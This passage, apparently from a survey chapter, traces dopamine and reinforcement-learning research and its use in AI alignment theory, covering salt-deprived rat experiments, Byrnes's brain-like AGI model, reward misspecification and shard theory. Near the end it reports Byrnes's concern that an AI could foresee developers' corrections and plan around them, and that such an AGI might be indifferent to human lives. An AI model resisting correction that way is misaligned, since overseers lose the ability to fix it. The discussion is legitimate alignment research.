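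*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a range in mice. Eight mice learned that four odours meant water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Of 78 identified dopamine neurons, 50 met the criteria for analysis. Some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. On average, the neurons' responses implied that a reward lost 44 per cent of its value with each second of delay, but the rate varied widely.

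The researchers could estimate the delay from the neurons' combined responses. For the three longer delays, but not the shortest, this worked better than a model with one discount factor. They also compared 43 neurons across two tasks, the second of which carried the mouse along a virtual corridor towards water. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks correlated at 0.45, which suggests that the time scale depends partly on the neuron and not just on the task.

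The study offers an explanation for why people and animals typically discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, whereas TD learning discounts at a constant rate. Neurons that each discount at their own constant rate can produce the observed curve when their outputs are combined. However, the mice's impatience, as measured by licking, was unrelated to their neurons' discount factors, so it remains a conjecture that these neurons explain the behaviour.

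A companion study, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues' *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), combined the two ideas. Margarida Sousa began the project after hearing a talk by Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2020 paper, according to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025). Mice smelled odours that predicted rewards of particular sizes or delays. The neurons differed in how much weight they gave to immediate or later rewards and, separately, in how optimistic they were about reward size. Together they formed a map of how much reward might come and when. The evidence again depends heavily on a few animals. Sousa and colleagues list 43 identified neurons in six mice, with 17 from one mouse.

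When rewards usually came late, the neurons shifted to give late rewards more weight, but the optimistic ones stayed relatively optimistic, as Dabney and colleagues had predicted. In simulations, agents with such a map could change strategy when they became hungry, without relearning everything. A hungry agent can give more weight to the part of the map that holds small, quick rewards.

### What the precedent is worth

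An AlphaGalileo press release on the Masset study, *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, calls the relation between AI and neuroscience "a two-way street". That description fits the history since Kamin's experiments on rats as a whole, but in this case most of the influence ran from AI to neuroscience. Distributional learning was already improving game-playing programs before Dabney and colleagues compared it with data from mice, and it would have kept improving them even if the mouse data had not matched.

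Brain research has so far influenced AI less than AI has influenced brain research. Masset and colleagues suggest that their result favours AI designs that run several discount factors in parallel. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* cites the dopamine findings as a reason to regard its distributional method as biologically meaningful and not just a technical trick. Neither example involves a finding about the brain improving an AI system.

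The episode shows that a learning rule can be precise enough to run in a computer and to make risky predictions about individual neurons, and that researchers can test it in both places. That supports the first link of the argument, about how brains learn, and shows that the third link, from brains to AI systems, is possible at the level of a learning rule. However, Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly fit a simple TD model when such a model could solve the task, as it could when an animal waits for water after a smell.

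Distributional reinforcement learning does not support the second link, from learning to values. Dabney and colleagues applied the same rule to a program playing *Ms. Pac-Man* for points and to thirsty mice receiving water. The rule takes either reward as given, as ordinary TD learning does. Predicting a whole distribution of rewards does no more to determine which values a learner acquires than predicting the average did. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, similarly argues that brain data can help identify how someone decides, but no measurement can establish what is good for them, and the same goes for the reward signals inside an AI system.

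The rule comes closest to producing a preference in attitudes to risk. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) shows that unequal learning from good and bad surprises leads to the same valuations as an established economic theory of people who dislike disappointment. Someone who valued the coin toss as the predictor with t = 0.2 does would take a certain 3 over an even chance of 0 or 10. Someone with t = 0.8 would turn down a certain 7 for the same gamble. An agent with the whole range of predictors could switch between avoiding risk and seeking it. Dabney and colleagues give the example of a rat that needs a certain amount of cheese to avoid starving and should gamble if only the largest prize is enough. The rule could therefore help explain how much risk the rat will take to get cheese.

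## First uses in alignment, 2015 to 2021

Around 2015, some alignment researchers hoped to build AI systems that would learn human values from people and then act on them. Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley saw that none of these plans had a satisfactory definition of human values. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), he took a definition from reinforcement learning.

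### Human values as summaries of past reward

Economists usually describe what people want through their choices. Sotala objected that this ignores the reasons for those choices. In one psychological test, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and end up with two, although they understand the rule. An economist who looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

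Sotala suggested that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. On his account, the good or bad feeling attached to each concept holds at least part of the brain's value function. He found a simple parallel in DeepMind's Atari-playing program, whose network gave similar representations to screens that looked different but had similar value. Fear also spreads in a way that resembles temporal-difference learning, in which value moves back from an outcome to the events before it. For example, someone attacked on a street may come to dread the thought of walking there.

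People can want things they do not enjoy, as addicts do, so Sotala had to decide which feelings count towards a value. He chose enjoyment, because wanting without it seemed closer to compulsion, and called this a preliminary conjecture. His definition of a value as a summary of past rewards is harder to reconcile with his own example of rats that lack salt, which start to want an intensely salty taste before they have ever found it pleasant. Sotala cited this to show that the feelings attached to a concept adjust to the body's needs, but under his definition the rats should not have valued the taste before enjoying it.

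Also in 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording published *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*. The paper proposed that the brain, like an artificial neural network, is trained using cost functions, which are measures of error that training reduces. It also proposed that genes supply different cost functions to different brain areas and at different stages of development. Genes would then only have to provide signals that lead the cortex to learn a circuit for recognising faces, for example, rather than specify the finished circuit. The paper was about brains and machine learning in general, but Byrnes later drew on it for his work on alignment.

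### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Byrnes also drew on a more thorough version of the experiment with salt-deprived rats. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a small tube implanted in each rat's mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the tube delivered a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

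After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar water. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, though they had avoided it on those days.

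The rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them keen on levers. Later that day the researchers delivered the salt water again, and the rats showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, 40 times as often as before. After the rats had recovered for several days with free access to salt, the salt lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the test.

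In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. The combination of lever and salt appetite raised Fos by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons sit, but the groups were small. The paper's summary also lists the orbitofrontal cortex among the activated regions, although the increase there was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

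### Why a stored value cannot explain the result

Suppose a squirt of very salty water is worth −1 to a rat. After training, a temporal-difference learner also gives the lever a value of about −1. The injection changes what salt would be worth, perhaps to +1, but the lever's stored value stays at −1 until the rat tastes salt again, and the test provided no salt. A missing squirt produces an error of 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, so repeated trials without salt could raise the lever's value to 0. That would make the rats indifferent to the lever but not attracted to it, and it could not affect their behaviour on the first trial.

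Kent Berridge had long argued that motivation involves more than learned predictions. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) distinguished "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting" (or *incentive salience*), the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, and both from learning to predict the reward. They concluded that dopamine produces wanting, but not liking or learning. Steinberg's later experiment makes it hard to deny that dopamine has a role in learning, but dopamine could produce wanting as well. The salt experiment separates wanting from what the rats had learned about the lever's value, but not from liking, since more than 80 per cent of the rats showed signs of pleasure at the lever alone.

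Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. Leaving out later rewards, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ stands for the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value stands. If r is −1 and salt appetite raises κ to 7.4, the logarithm is 2 and the pull becomes +1. The formula describes the reversal but does not explain why only the salt lever changed. Something in the rat must connect that particular lever with salt.

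Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, therefore argued that the lever had taught the rats to expect a taste that was both salty and unpleasant. Planning ahead would not be enough, because every memory of that taste was bad. One of their suggestions, which goes back to Pavlov, is that the cue comes to activate some of the brain regions that respond to the taste itself. The body's need for salt could then change the response to the cue just as it changes the response to real salt. The change in response to real salt is well documented. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats' dopamine neurons normally fire below their background rate when the animal tastes salt. After salt depletion, they fire more strongly for salt than for sugar.

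Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a simpler mechanism. The brain learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and adds them up according to current need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Each V is learned by the ordinary temporal-difference rule, and each m is the current weight of one need. A rat can learn that the lever predicts a lot of salt whether or not it likes salt at the time. When the injection changes the weight on salt, say from −1 to 1, the lever's value changes sign at once, without the rat needing to picture what happens next. Millidge and colleagues point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs. But the model reproduces the salt result only on the assumption that rats have a hardwired value function for salt. The direct evidence from dopamine neurons is also limited. It comes from 19 neurons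 in one monkey, some of which responded more to cues for banana and others to cues for juice.

### Byrnes's inner alignment post and its corrections

Byrnes's *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) presented the experiment to alignment researchers. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers trained it for. Byrnes treated evolution as the designer and "when short of salt, eat salt" as the goal. The rats had this goal before they ever needed it, and he hoped AI developers could learn from how the rats came to have it.

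In Byrnes's account, the regions beneath the cortex that supply rewards do not understand levers, so they need a signal that the cortex is thinking about salt. He favoured the explanation that a separate learner, probably in the amygdala, provides this signal. It is trained by the actual taste of salt and learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come just before the taste. The same patterns occur when the rat remembers or imagines salt, so the learner responds then too. If the rat's body lacks salt at that moment, an inborn circuit sends a reward. The equivalent in an AI system would be a program that learns to recognise what the system is thinking about and rewards it for thinking about the right things, though Byrnes did not know whether that was a good idea.

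The comparison makes the developers' task look easier than it is. Salt deficiency was new to these rats, but Robinson and Berridge note that wild animals often experience it, and natural selection shaped the circuit over many generations of salt-deprived animals. A developer preparing an AI system for a situation that no earlier system has faced has no comparable history to draw on.

Readers soon noticed that if thinking about salt were rewarding in itself, a rat could collect rewards by daydreaming. Byrnes corrected the proposal so that the rat was rewarded when its expectation of salt grew and penalised when it dropped the idea. In January 2022 he decided that this was probably the wrong explanation for the salt experiment, though he kept it for other cases. He had described the rats as carrying out a foresighted plan, but nibbling the lever had never produced salt. He now thought that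 when the brainstem receives a signal that something very good is coming, it energises the rat's behaviour towards whatever has its attention, in this case the lever. He also moved the separate learner from the amygdala to circuits that include the anterior insula, a part of the cortex. He still thought the post was "correct in spirit".

In the 2022 corrections, Byrnes also mentions studies he had not known about in 2020, in which rats fail at what looks like the same task. Robinson and Berridge had discussed such failures in the paper his post was about. By 2024 he had marked the post as deprecated, with "lots of mistakes and confusions", and directed readers to a replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

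The replacement contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they tested the rats, now thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain.

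To reconcile the two experiments, Byrnes distinguishes a general prediction of how well things are going from narrower predictions about the body, such as "salt is about to arrive". The general prediction reaches far ahead, but it adjusts to a new bodily state only through experience. Inborn circuits can respond differently to the narrow predictions as soon as the body's needs change, but those predictions reach only a few seconds or steps ahead. In the salt experiment, the squirt came the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap.

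Balleine had found a similar split within single animals. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but did not open the flap. The smell of food behind the flap could have caused this, but Byrnes cites a more systematic study from 1995 that also found experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

Byrnes is not sure that the salt experiment involved the narrow predictions. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt, and their ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty, so they could have generalised from experience. Something similar seems to happen when thirsty rats are offered very dilute sugar water. They work for it straight away, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have drunk when thirsty. If the rats in the salt experiment also generalised from experience, a stored value that takes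 the body's state into account could produce the result. Byrnes considers this explanation worth testing, though it is not his main guess. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified how quickly predictions about the body fade, at least in humans.

### The 2021 post on dopamine

Byrnes's *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021) needed even more correction. Phasic dopamine refers to the brief bursts and dips in dopamine activity that Schultz recorded in monkeys. Like Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, Byrnes argued that different parts of the brain receive different training signals, but he concentrated on dopamine, while they had emphasised another chemical, acetylcholine. He compared the usual reward prediction error to a single grade for a whole test. Other dopamine signals might be like separate grades for each section, or like being given the correct answer, as when a blow to the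 head shows that the animal should have flinched.

Byrnes's clearest evidence for separate grades came from songbirds, which learn to sing partly by listening to themselves. Fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in their ventral tegmental area send fibres to the brain's vocal system, and those are the neurons that signal errors in the song. He also made the bolder claim that no part of the brain does temporal-difference learning. He thought the brain predicts only the reward about to arrive, and that the system as a whole behaves much as if it used the algorithm.

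In January 2023 he added a warning that the post had "important errors". When a reader asked what they were, he replied that practically everything he had written about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. He called his account of how the brain computes prediction errors very strange, and could not remember why he had believed it. The 2024 article uses temporal-difference learning to explain how habits form.

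Byrnes mostly stood by his arguments for why a brain would benefit from several training signals. He also kept the idea of *learning from scratch*, that much of the brain produces nothing useful until it has learned from experience. The post's warning about AI depends more on that idea than on the anatomy. Byrnes feared that researchers would work out the brain's learning algorithm before they understood its inborn rewards, that they would then train powerful systems on simple rewards of their own choosing, and that those systems would end up with goals quite unlike human ones. His later theory of brain-like AGI starts from the same concern.

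## Brain-like AGI: inborn circuits that train a learning system

Byrnes developed that concern into a full theory in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of fifteen articles. He published it in 2022, revised it in January 2026 and has changed some articles since. The first half is mostly about the brain, and the second covers what programmers would have to put in place of the brain's inborn drives in a machine that learns as the brain does.

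### Two subsystems

Byrnes calls the part of the brain that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and the mostly inborn part the Steering Subsystem. *Two subsystems* places the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum in the Learning Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem's adjustable connections start out random, so at first it may just make the animal twitch. The Steering Subsystem holds many specific rules. For example, it raises goosebumps when the body is cold. When food is short, it produces hunger, rewards the cortex for getting food, and reduces growth and fertility.

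Some of these rules need no learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit that makes them run, which is useful when a single mistake could be fatal. The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem, mainly through rewards. Byrnes thinks that the cortex runs roughly similar algorithms in squirrels and people, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status largely because their rewards differ. Similarly, the same program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its rewards.

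The division resembles the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s, in which newer layers sit on top of an ancient reptilian brain. Neuroscientists have abandoned that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. Byrnes also rejects it and holds that both of his subsystems are at least half a billion years old. He thinks, however, that flexible intelligence needs a large learning part. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. These figures fit his view, but they do not show that the cortex starts out without useful content, a claim that evolutionary psychologists in particular dispute.

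### Why each subsystem needs its own senses

Signals from the eyes go both to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. Byrnes thinks an engineer would also send the signals to both places, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution.

A dark shape growing in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird. The mouse's superior colliculus contains a fixed detector for such shapes. Its output means the same thing in every mouse, so genes can specify a connection from it to the escape circuit. Some neurons in the visual cortex may also come to represent growing dark shapes, but genes cannot specify a connection to them in advance, because which neurons do so depends on what that mouse has seen and how its connections happened to start out.

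Fixed detectors are crude. A detector for venomous spiders will also respond to centipedes, and will miss an odd-looking spider that sits still. People also have no inborn detector for debt, popularity or an insult, because they learn these concepts during their lives, yet an insult can make the heart race. To explain how learned concepts can set off inborn reactions, Byrnes proposes a set of small learners whose outputs the genes can connect to those reactions in advance.

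### The short-term and long-term predictors

A golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "fore" will soon flinch at the shout. Byrnes attributes this to a *short-term predictor*, a supervised learner with three kinds of signal. The *supervisor* is the blow, which shows when the golfer should have flinched. The *output* is the command to flinch. The *context* is any other information the predictor can use, including the sound of the shout and the learned idea of being on a golf course. When a context signal tends to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor, the predictor strengthens that signal's connection to the output. Genes have to wire up only the supervisor and the output, because the predictor learns which context signals are useful.

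Digestion needs predictions that reach further ahead, since it works faster if the enzymes are ready before the food arrives. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2024), Byrnes builds a *long-term predictor* by letting a short-term predictor's output help determine its own supervisor. An inborn circuit switches between two modes:

- In override mode, the circuit has direct evidence, such as food in the mouth and too few enzymes. It ignores the prediction and sends the correct answer as the supervisor.
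- In defer-to-predictor mode, the circuit has no such evidence. It produces as many enzymes as the prediction calls for, and sends the same prediction back as the supervisor.

While the circuit defers to the predictor and nothing changes, the prediction matches its target, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. If the person walks into a restaurant, the prediction rises, and the new prediction becomes the target for the one just before it, which is the central step of temporal-difference learning. Eventually the circuit overrides the prediction with a ground-truth value, and over time the predictor learns to predict the value of the next override, even if it is ten minutes away.

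Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, and then the fear suddenly disappeared for good. On Byrnes's reading, the predictor kept predicting fear and the brainstem kept following the prediction, so at first the boy learned nothing. Eventually an inborn circuit overrode the prediction and shut the reaction down. If the prediction was 0.9 and the override was 0, the error was −0.9, and the predictor changed at once. The textbook rule with discounting would reduce the fear slightly at every step, so the sudden change favours Byrnes's version, though this is only one anecdote. He says it may feel like "speculation piled on top of speculation".

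### Thought assessors

Byrnes proposes that the brain has many of these predictors, perhaps hundreds, which he calls *thought assessors*. One predicts goosebumps, another the release of the stress hormone cortisol, another crying. They all take as context whatever the cortex is representing, whether a sight, a memory or a plan. An adult's idea of kittens shivering in the rain is a learned pattern, so genes could not specify its location in the brain. But the crying assessor has learned that such patterns tend to come before tears, and its output travels along a connection that the genes do specify.

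One assessor predicts *valence*, the brain's overall signal of how good or bad the current thought is, and this prediction serves as the value function in Byrnes's model. A thought with positive valence persists and can guide action, while the cortex replaces a thought with negative valence. The Steering Subsystem can accept the prediction or override it, based partly on the other assessors' outputs. Byrnes would say that such an override made the rats rush to the salt lever.

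Byrnes places the assessors mainly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, and thinks dopamine neurons carry the signals that train them. Some dopamine neurons fire when something unpleasant happens, which is odd for a reward signal but would make sense if they train assessors for freezing or stress. He says he has no conclusive evidence for the scheme. In 2024 he removed one of his supporting arguments after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected his interpretation of a finding on dopamine neurons.

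### Fetching a sweater

In Byrnes's example of how the parts work together, a person downstairs feels cold and thinks of putting on a cosy sweater. The valence assessor, trained by past experience, gives this idea a positive guess. The Steering Subsystem has no evidence about the sweater yet, so it defers to this guess, and the positive valence keeps the person going through the thirty-second climb upstairs. Once the sweater is on, inborn circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the guess with a positive signal of their own. If the sweater were damp, the overriding signal would be lower than the guess, and the idea would be less appealing next time.

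There are 100 steps of 0.3 seconds between the idea and the sweater. A simple temporal-difference learner moves value back by one step per attempt, so it would need many attempts to connect the warmth to the idea. Byrnes thinks people learn much faster because the idea of putting on the sweater stays active the whole time, so the warmth can raise its value directly. The same mechanism would explain how people can plan a holiday a month ahead.

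Interruptions complicate this account. If a phone alarm goes off while someone is solving an equation, the thought of the coming appointment may be pleasant or unpleasant, but that doesn't show whether the last step in the algebra was a good one. In June 2026, Byrnes added the suggestion that the brain briefly stops learning at such moments.

### The next reward or the sum of rewards

The textbook value function, which Byrnes calls the "summation" version, adds up all future rewards, usually with a discount. The value function in his own model, the "switch" version, predicts only the next override, whenever it comes. The two give the same result in Go, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, but they differ when rewards continue over time.

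Suppose a stubbed toe hurts for 20 seconds one time and 40 seconds another time, and each second of pain counts as −1. Without discounting, the summation version gives −20 for the first and −40 for the second, while the switch version gives −1 for both. Byrnes says that the longer pain does not seem twice as bad to him, and that five minutes later he would not remember which was which. He connects this to the peak-end rule, a finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

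Discounting weakens the example by removing most of the difference between the values of the two pains. If each second counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the summation version gives about −8.8 for the short pain and −9.9 for the long one. People may also remember a pain differently from how they predict it. Byrnes concedes that each version can reproduce the other's behaviour if rewards can depend on the value function.

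The switch version seems to have trouble with delayed harm. Suppose a jelly bean tastes good now, but eating it means a monster will bite off the eater's arm tomorrow. The next reward is the taste, so the switch version seems to imply that the eater will take the jelly bean. Byrnes replies that the eater can think about tomorrow, and that the valence assessor then judges the whole plan, including the monster attack. Foresight therefore depends on what the eater thinks of. Byrnes does not think the choice between the two versions matters much for the theory as a whole.

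### How social motives could be inborn

A theory of human values has to explain why people care what others feel and think. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) begins with goslings. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, normally its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and then follows it. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that its signal trains a "mother" assessor on whatever the gosling is seeing during those few hours, after which the training stops permanently. In this account, the gosling is then rewarded for being near whatever the assessor scores highly, which keeps it close to its mother. The inborn circuit now responds to one particular goose, whose appearance genes could not have specified. Byrnes calls this plausible but says he hasn't read enough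 of the research to know whether it is correct.

In people, he concentrates on the desire to be liked and admired. He considers it inborn because children want admiration very early, in situations where it brings them no obvious benefit. He also argues that adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help them more. The adult example is weak evidence, since someone who had learned that admiration from important people is usually useful might react the same way. Studies of rodents offer firmer support for inborn social circuits in general, because researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression.

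The difficulty is that social situations consist of learned concepts. If an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies the listener is stupid, no inborn detector can recognise the insult. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit that could work in four steps:

1. Brainstem detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking activate an inborn signal that another person is present.
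2. A short-term predictor learns to activate the same signal when the cortex is merely thinking about a person.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from the body's own sensations. Any feeling that the assessors predict at that moment is then likely to be the other person's, as the brain imagines it.
4. The Steering Subsystem converts that feeling into a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the brain currently treats the person as a friend or an enemy.

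If Ahmed is a friend and seems pleased, the result is a reward. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also produces the desire for approval. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when Ahmed is often thinking about the person looking at him. A reward for Ahmed's pleasure then becomes a reward for Ahmed's pleasure at thinking about that person. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four types:

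| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

The second step, in which a thought is enough to trigger the reward, keeps such motives stable. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, people would soon learn to avoid the punishment by closing their eyes. Because the belief that a spider is nearby is also punishing, they have a reason to deal with the spider. Since a thought is enough, people can also feel sympathy for a friend in another country.

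Sympathy of this kind does not always lead to kindness. A friend's suffering is unpleasant, and people can stop the unpleasantness by looking away or by starting to see the friend as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person. Byrnes thinks that the desire for approval often prevents this, because people like to imagine others admiring their compassion. A reader objected that approval explains why people obey norms but not why anyone began to punish those who break them. Byrnes answered that people first got angry when others' behaviour made their own lives worse, and that people could later use anger to show which norms they support.

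He is much less sure of the social circuits than of the two subsystems and calls his specific examples speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

### What a brain-like AGI would want

Byrnes sorts what could go into an AGI's Steering Subsystem by whether general intelligence needs it. An AGI probably needs something like curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to people and language. It does not need compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but still understand the world. Developers could also add drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell.

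From this he concludes that a brain-like AGI would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die. Its developers would give it the drives it needed to work and others they found useful, but it would lack compassion unless someone had worked out how to program it.

Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher, divides the brain into a learning part and an inborn part, much as Byrnes does, but he does not expect catastrophic accidents with AGI. The two disagree about where considered goals come from. Hawkins associates them with the learning part and only the cruder urges with the inborn part. Byrnes thinks any chain of reasons for why a hunger striker cares about freedom, and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes, must end in an inborn drive. He adds that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

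The MuZero example shows that a reinforcement learner needs some reward, but not that the reward must be social. An AGI that depended on people for electricity might come to value them for that reason. Byrnes would answer that such a value lasts only as long as it predicts reward, so it would fade once the AGI could get electricity without people.

Developers of reinforcement learning systems fix a bad reward function by training an agent, seeing what it does, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it. In 2025 he called for a field of *reward function design*, because researchers have put far more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what to reward. Curiosity is one of the few existing ideas he lists. Copying human social drives is another possibility, but he has strong doubts about whether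 a drive for approval would work in an AGI, and sympathy would bring its side effects.

### Means and ends

Even with good rewards, a learner may come to value things that were only steps towards them. When Byrnes first got a smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was reaching for it without knowing why, because credit assignment had made reaching for the phone attractive in itself. He concludes that the brain does not sharply separate means from ends, since a thought with high valence has the same effect whether it is about a means or an end.

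This causes trouble for an AI system that tries to learn what people want from their choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. If she only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. They show how badly a mistake of this kind can turn out with a model that has just three states:

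- In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the instrumental state the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- In the terminal state the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns the agent 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent has learned a slightly wrong reward function that gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1, because people value being there. Under this function, a full cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

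The general theorem concerns a learned reward function r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value function V. Apart from scale and a constant, r̂ equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where β is the degree of confusion, between 0 and 1. However small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises r̂ earns −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards can produce this confusion. The method assumes that people choose between short sequences of events according to the rewards in them. If people also consider what each sequence will lead to, and each sequence is a single step, then with unlimited data the method learns V, up to a constant. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of V and the rewards. The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion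 is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat.

The theorem is about AI systems that learn from people, and it does not depend on any theory of the brain. Byrnes's account suggests the problem could be worse than Marklund and colleagues assume. They suppose people have a true reward function, separate from their value function, that a better method might recover. If the brain does not keep means and ends apart, people may not be able to say which of their preferences are means and which are ends. In Byrnes's model, a habit that stops leading to reward eventually loses its appeal, but the agent in the example cannot correct itself this way because the mistake is in the reward function it learns from.

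### Which systems the theory covers

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come earlier or later than that. He does not apply the theory to today's language models, which he regards as a profoundly different kind of algorithm. In January 2026 he wrote that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He thinks this helps them follow instructions sensibly, but also prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know. He wrote that they are far from being able to, for example, found a company and build it over several years, without human help, to a billion dollars in annual revenue.

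Part of this assessment soon went out of date, because by December 2026 newer models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The company example has held up better, since the software tasks that AI agents often finish alone would take a skilled person closer to days than years. If the mathematical progress came largely from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than imitation, then by Byrnes's argument the models may be losing some of the safety that he credits to imitation. His warnings about badly chosen reward functions would then begin to apply to language models too.

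## Shard theory: values as products of past reinforcement

In Byrnes's account, the inborn part of the brain does a great deal, including marking other people as friends or enemies. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner thought much cruder inborn rewards might be enough. In September 2022 they proposed that ordinary learning turns simple rewards, such as the taste of sugar, into the wide range of things people care about.

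Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory rests on three assumptions, all of which Pope and Turner consider fairly mainstream:

1. The cortex starts out roughly random. Genes may lay out its large-scale plan, but they do not specify most of the local connections, so most of its circuits learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense.
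2. The brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Pope and Turner think this builds a person's model of the world, much as pre-training does for a language model.
3. The brain does reinforcement learning. Inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain supply rewards, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward, so that they become more likely in similar contexts.

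Pope and Turner infer from the first assumption that genes cannot directly make anyone afraid of death, because death is a learned concept. Byrnes addresses this problem with his thought assessors. Pope and Turner attribute more to learning, and admit that they do not understand how the brain produces reactions such as embarrassment after sending a drunken text message.

The dopamine experiments support the third assumption, at least for simple learning about food and drink. The first assumption is the most disputed. Behaviour geneticists object that many human values are partly heritable.

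### The baby and the juice pouch

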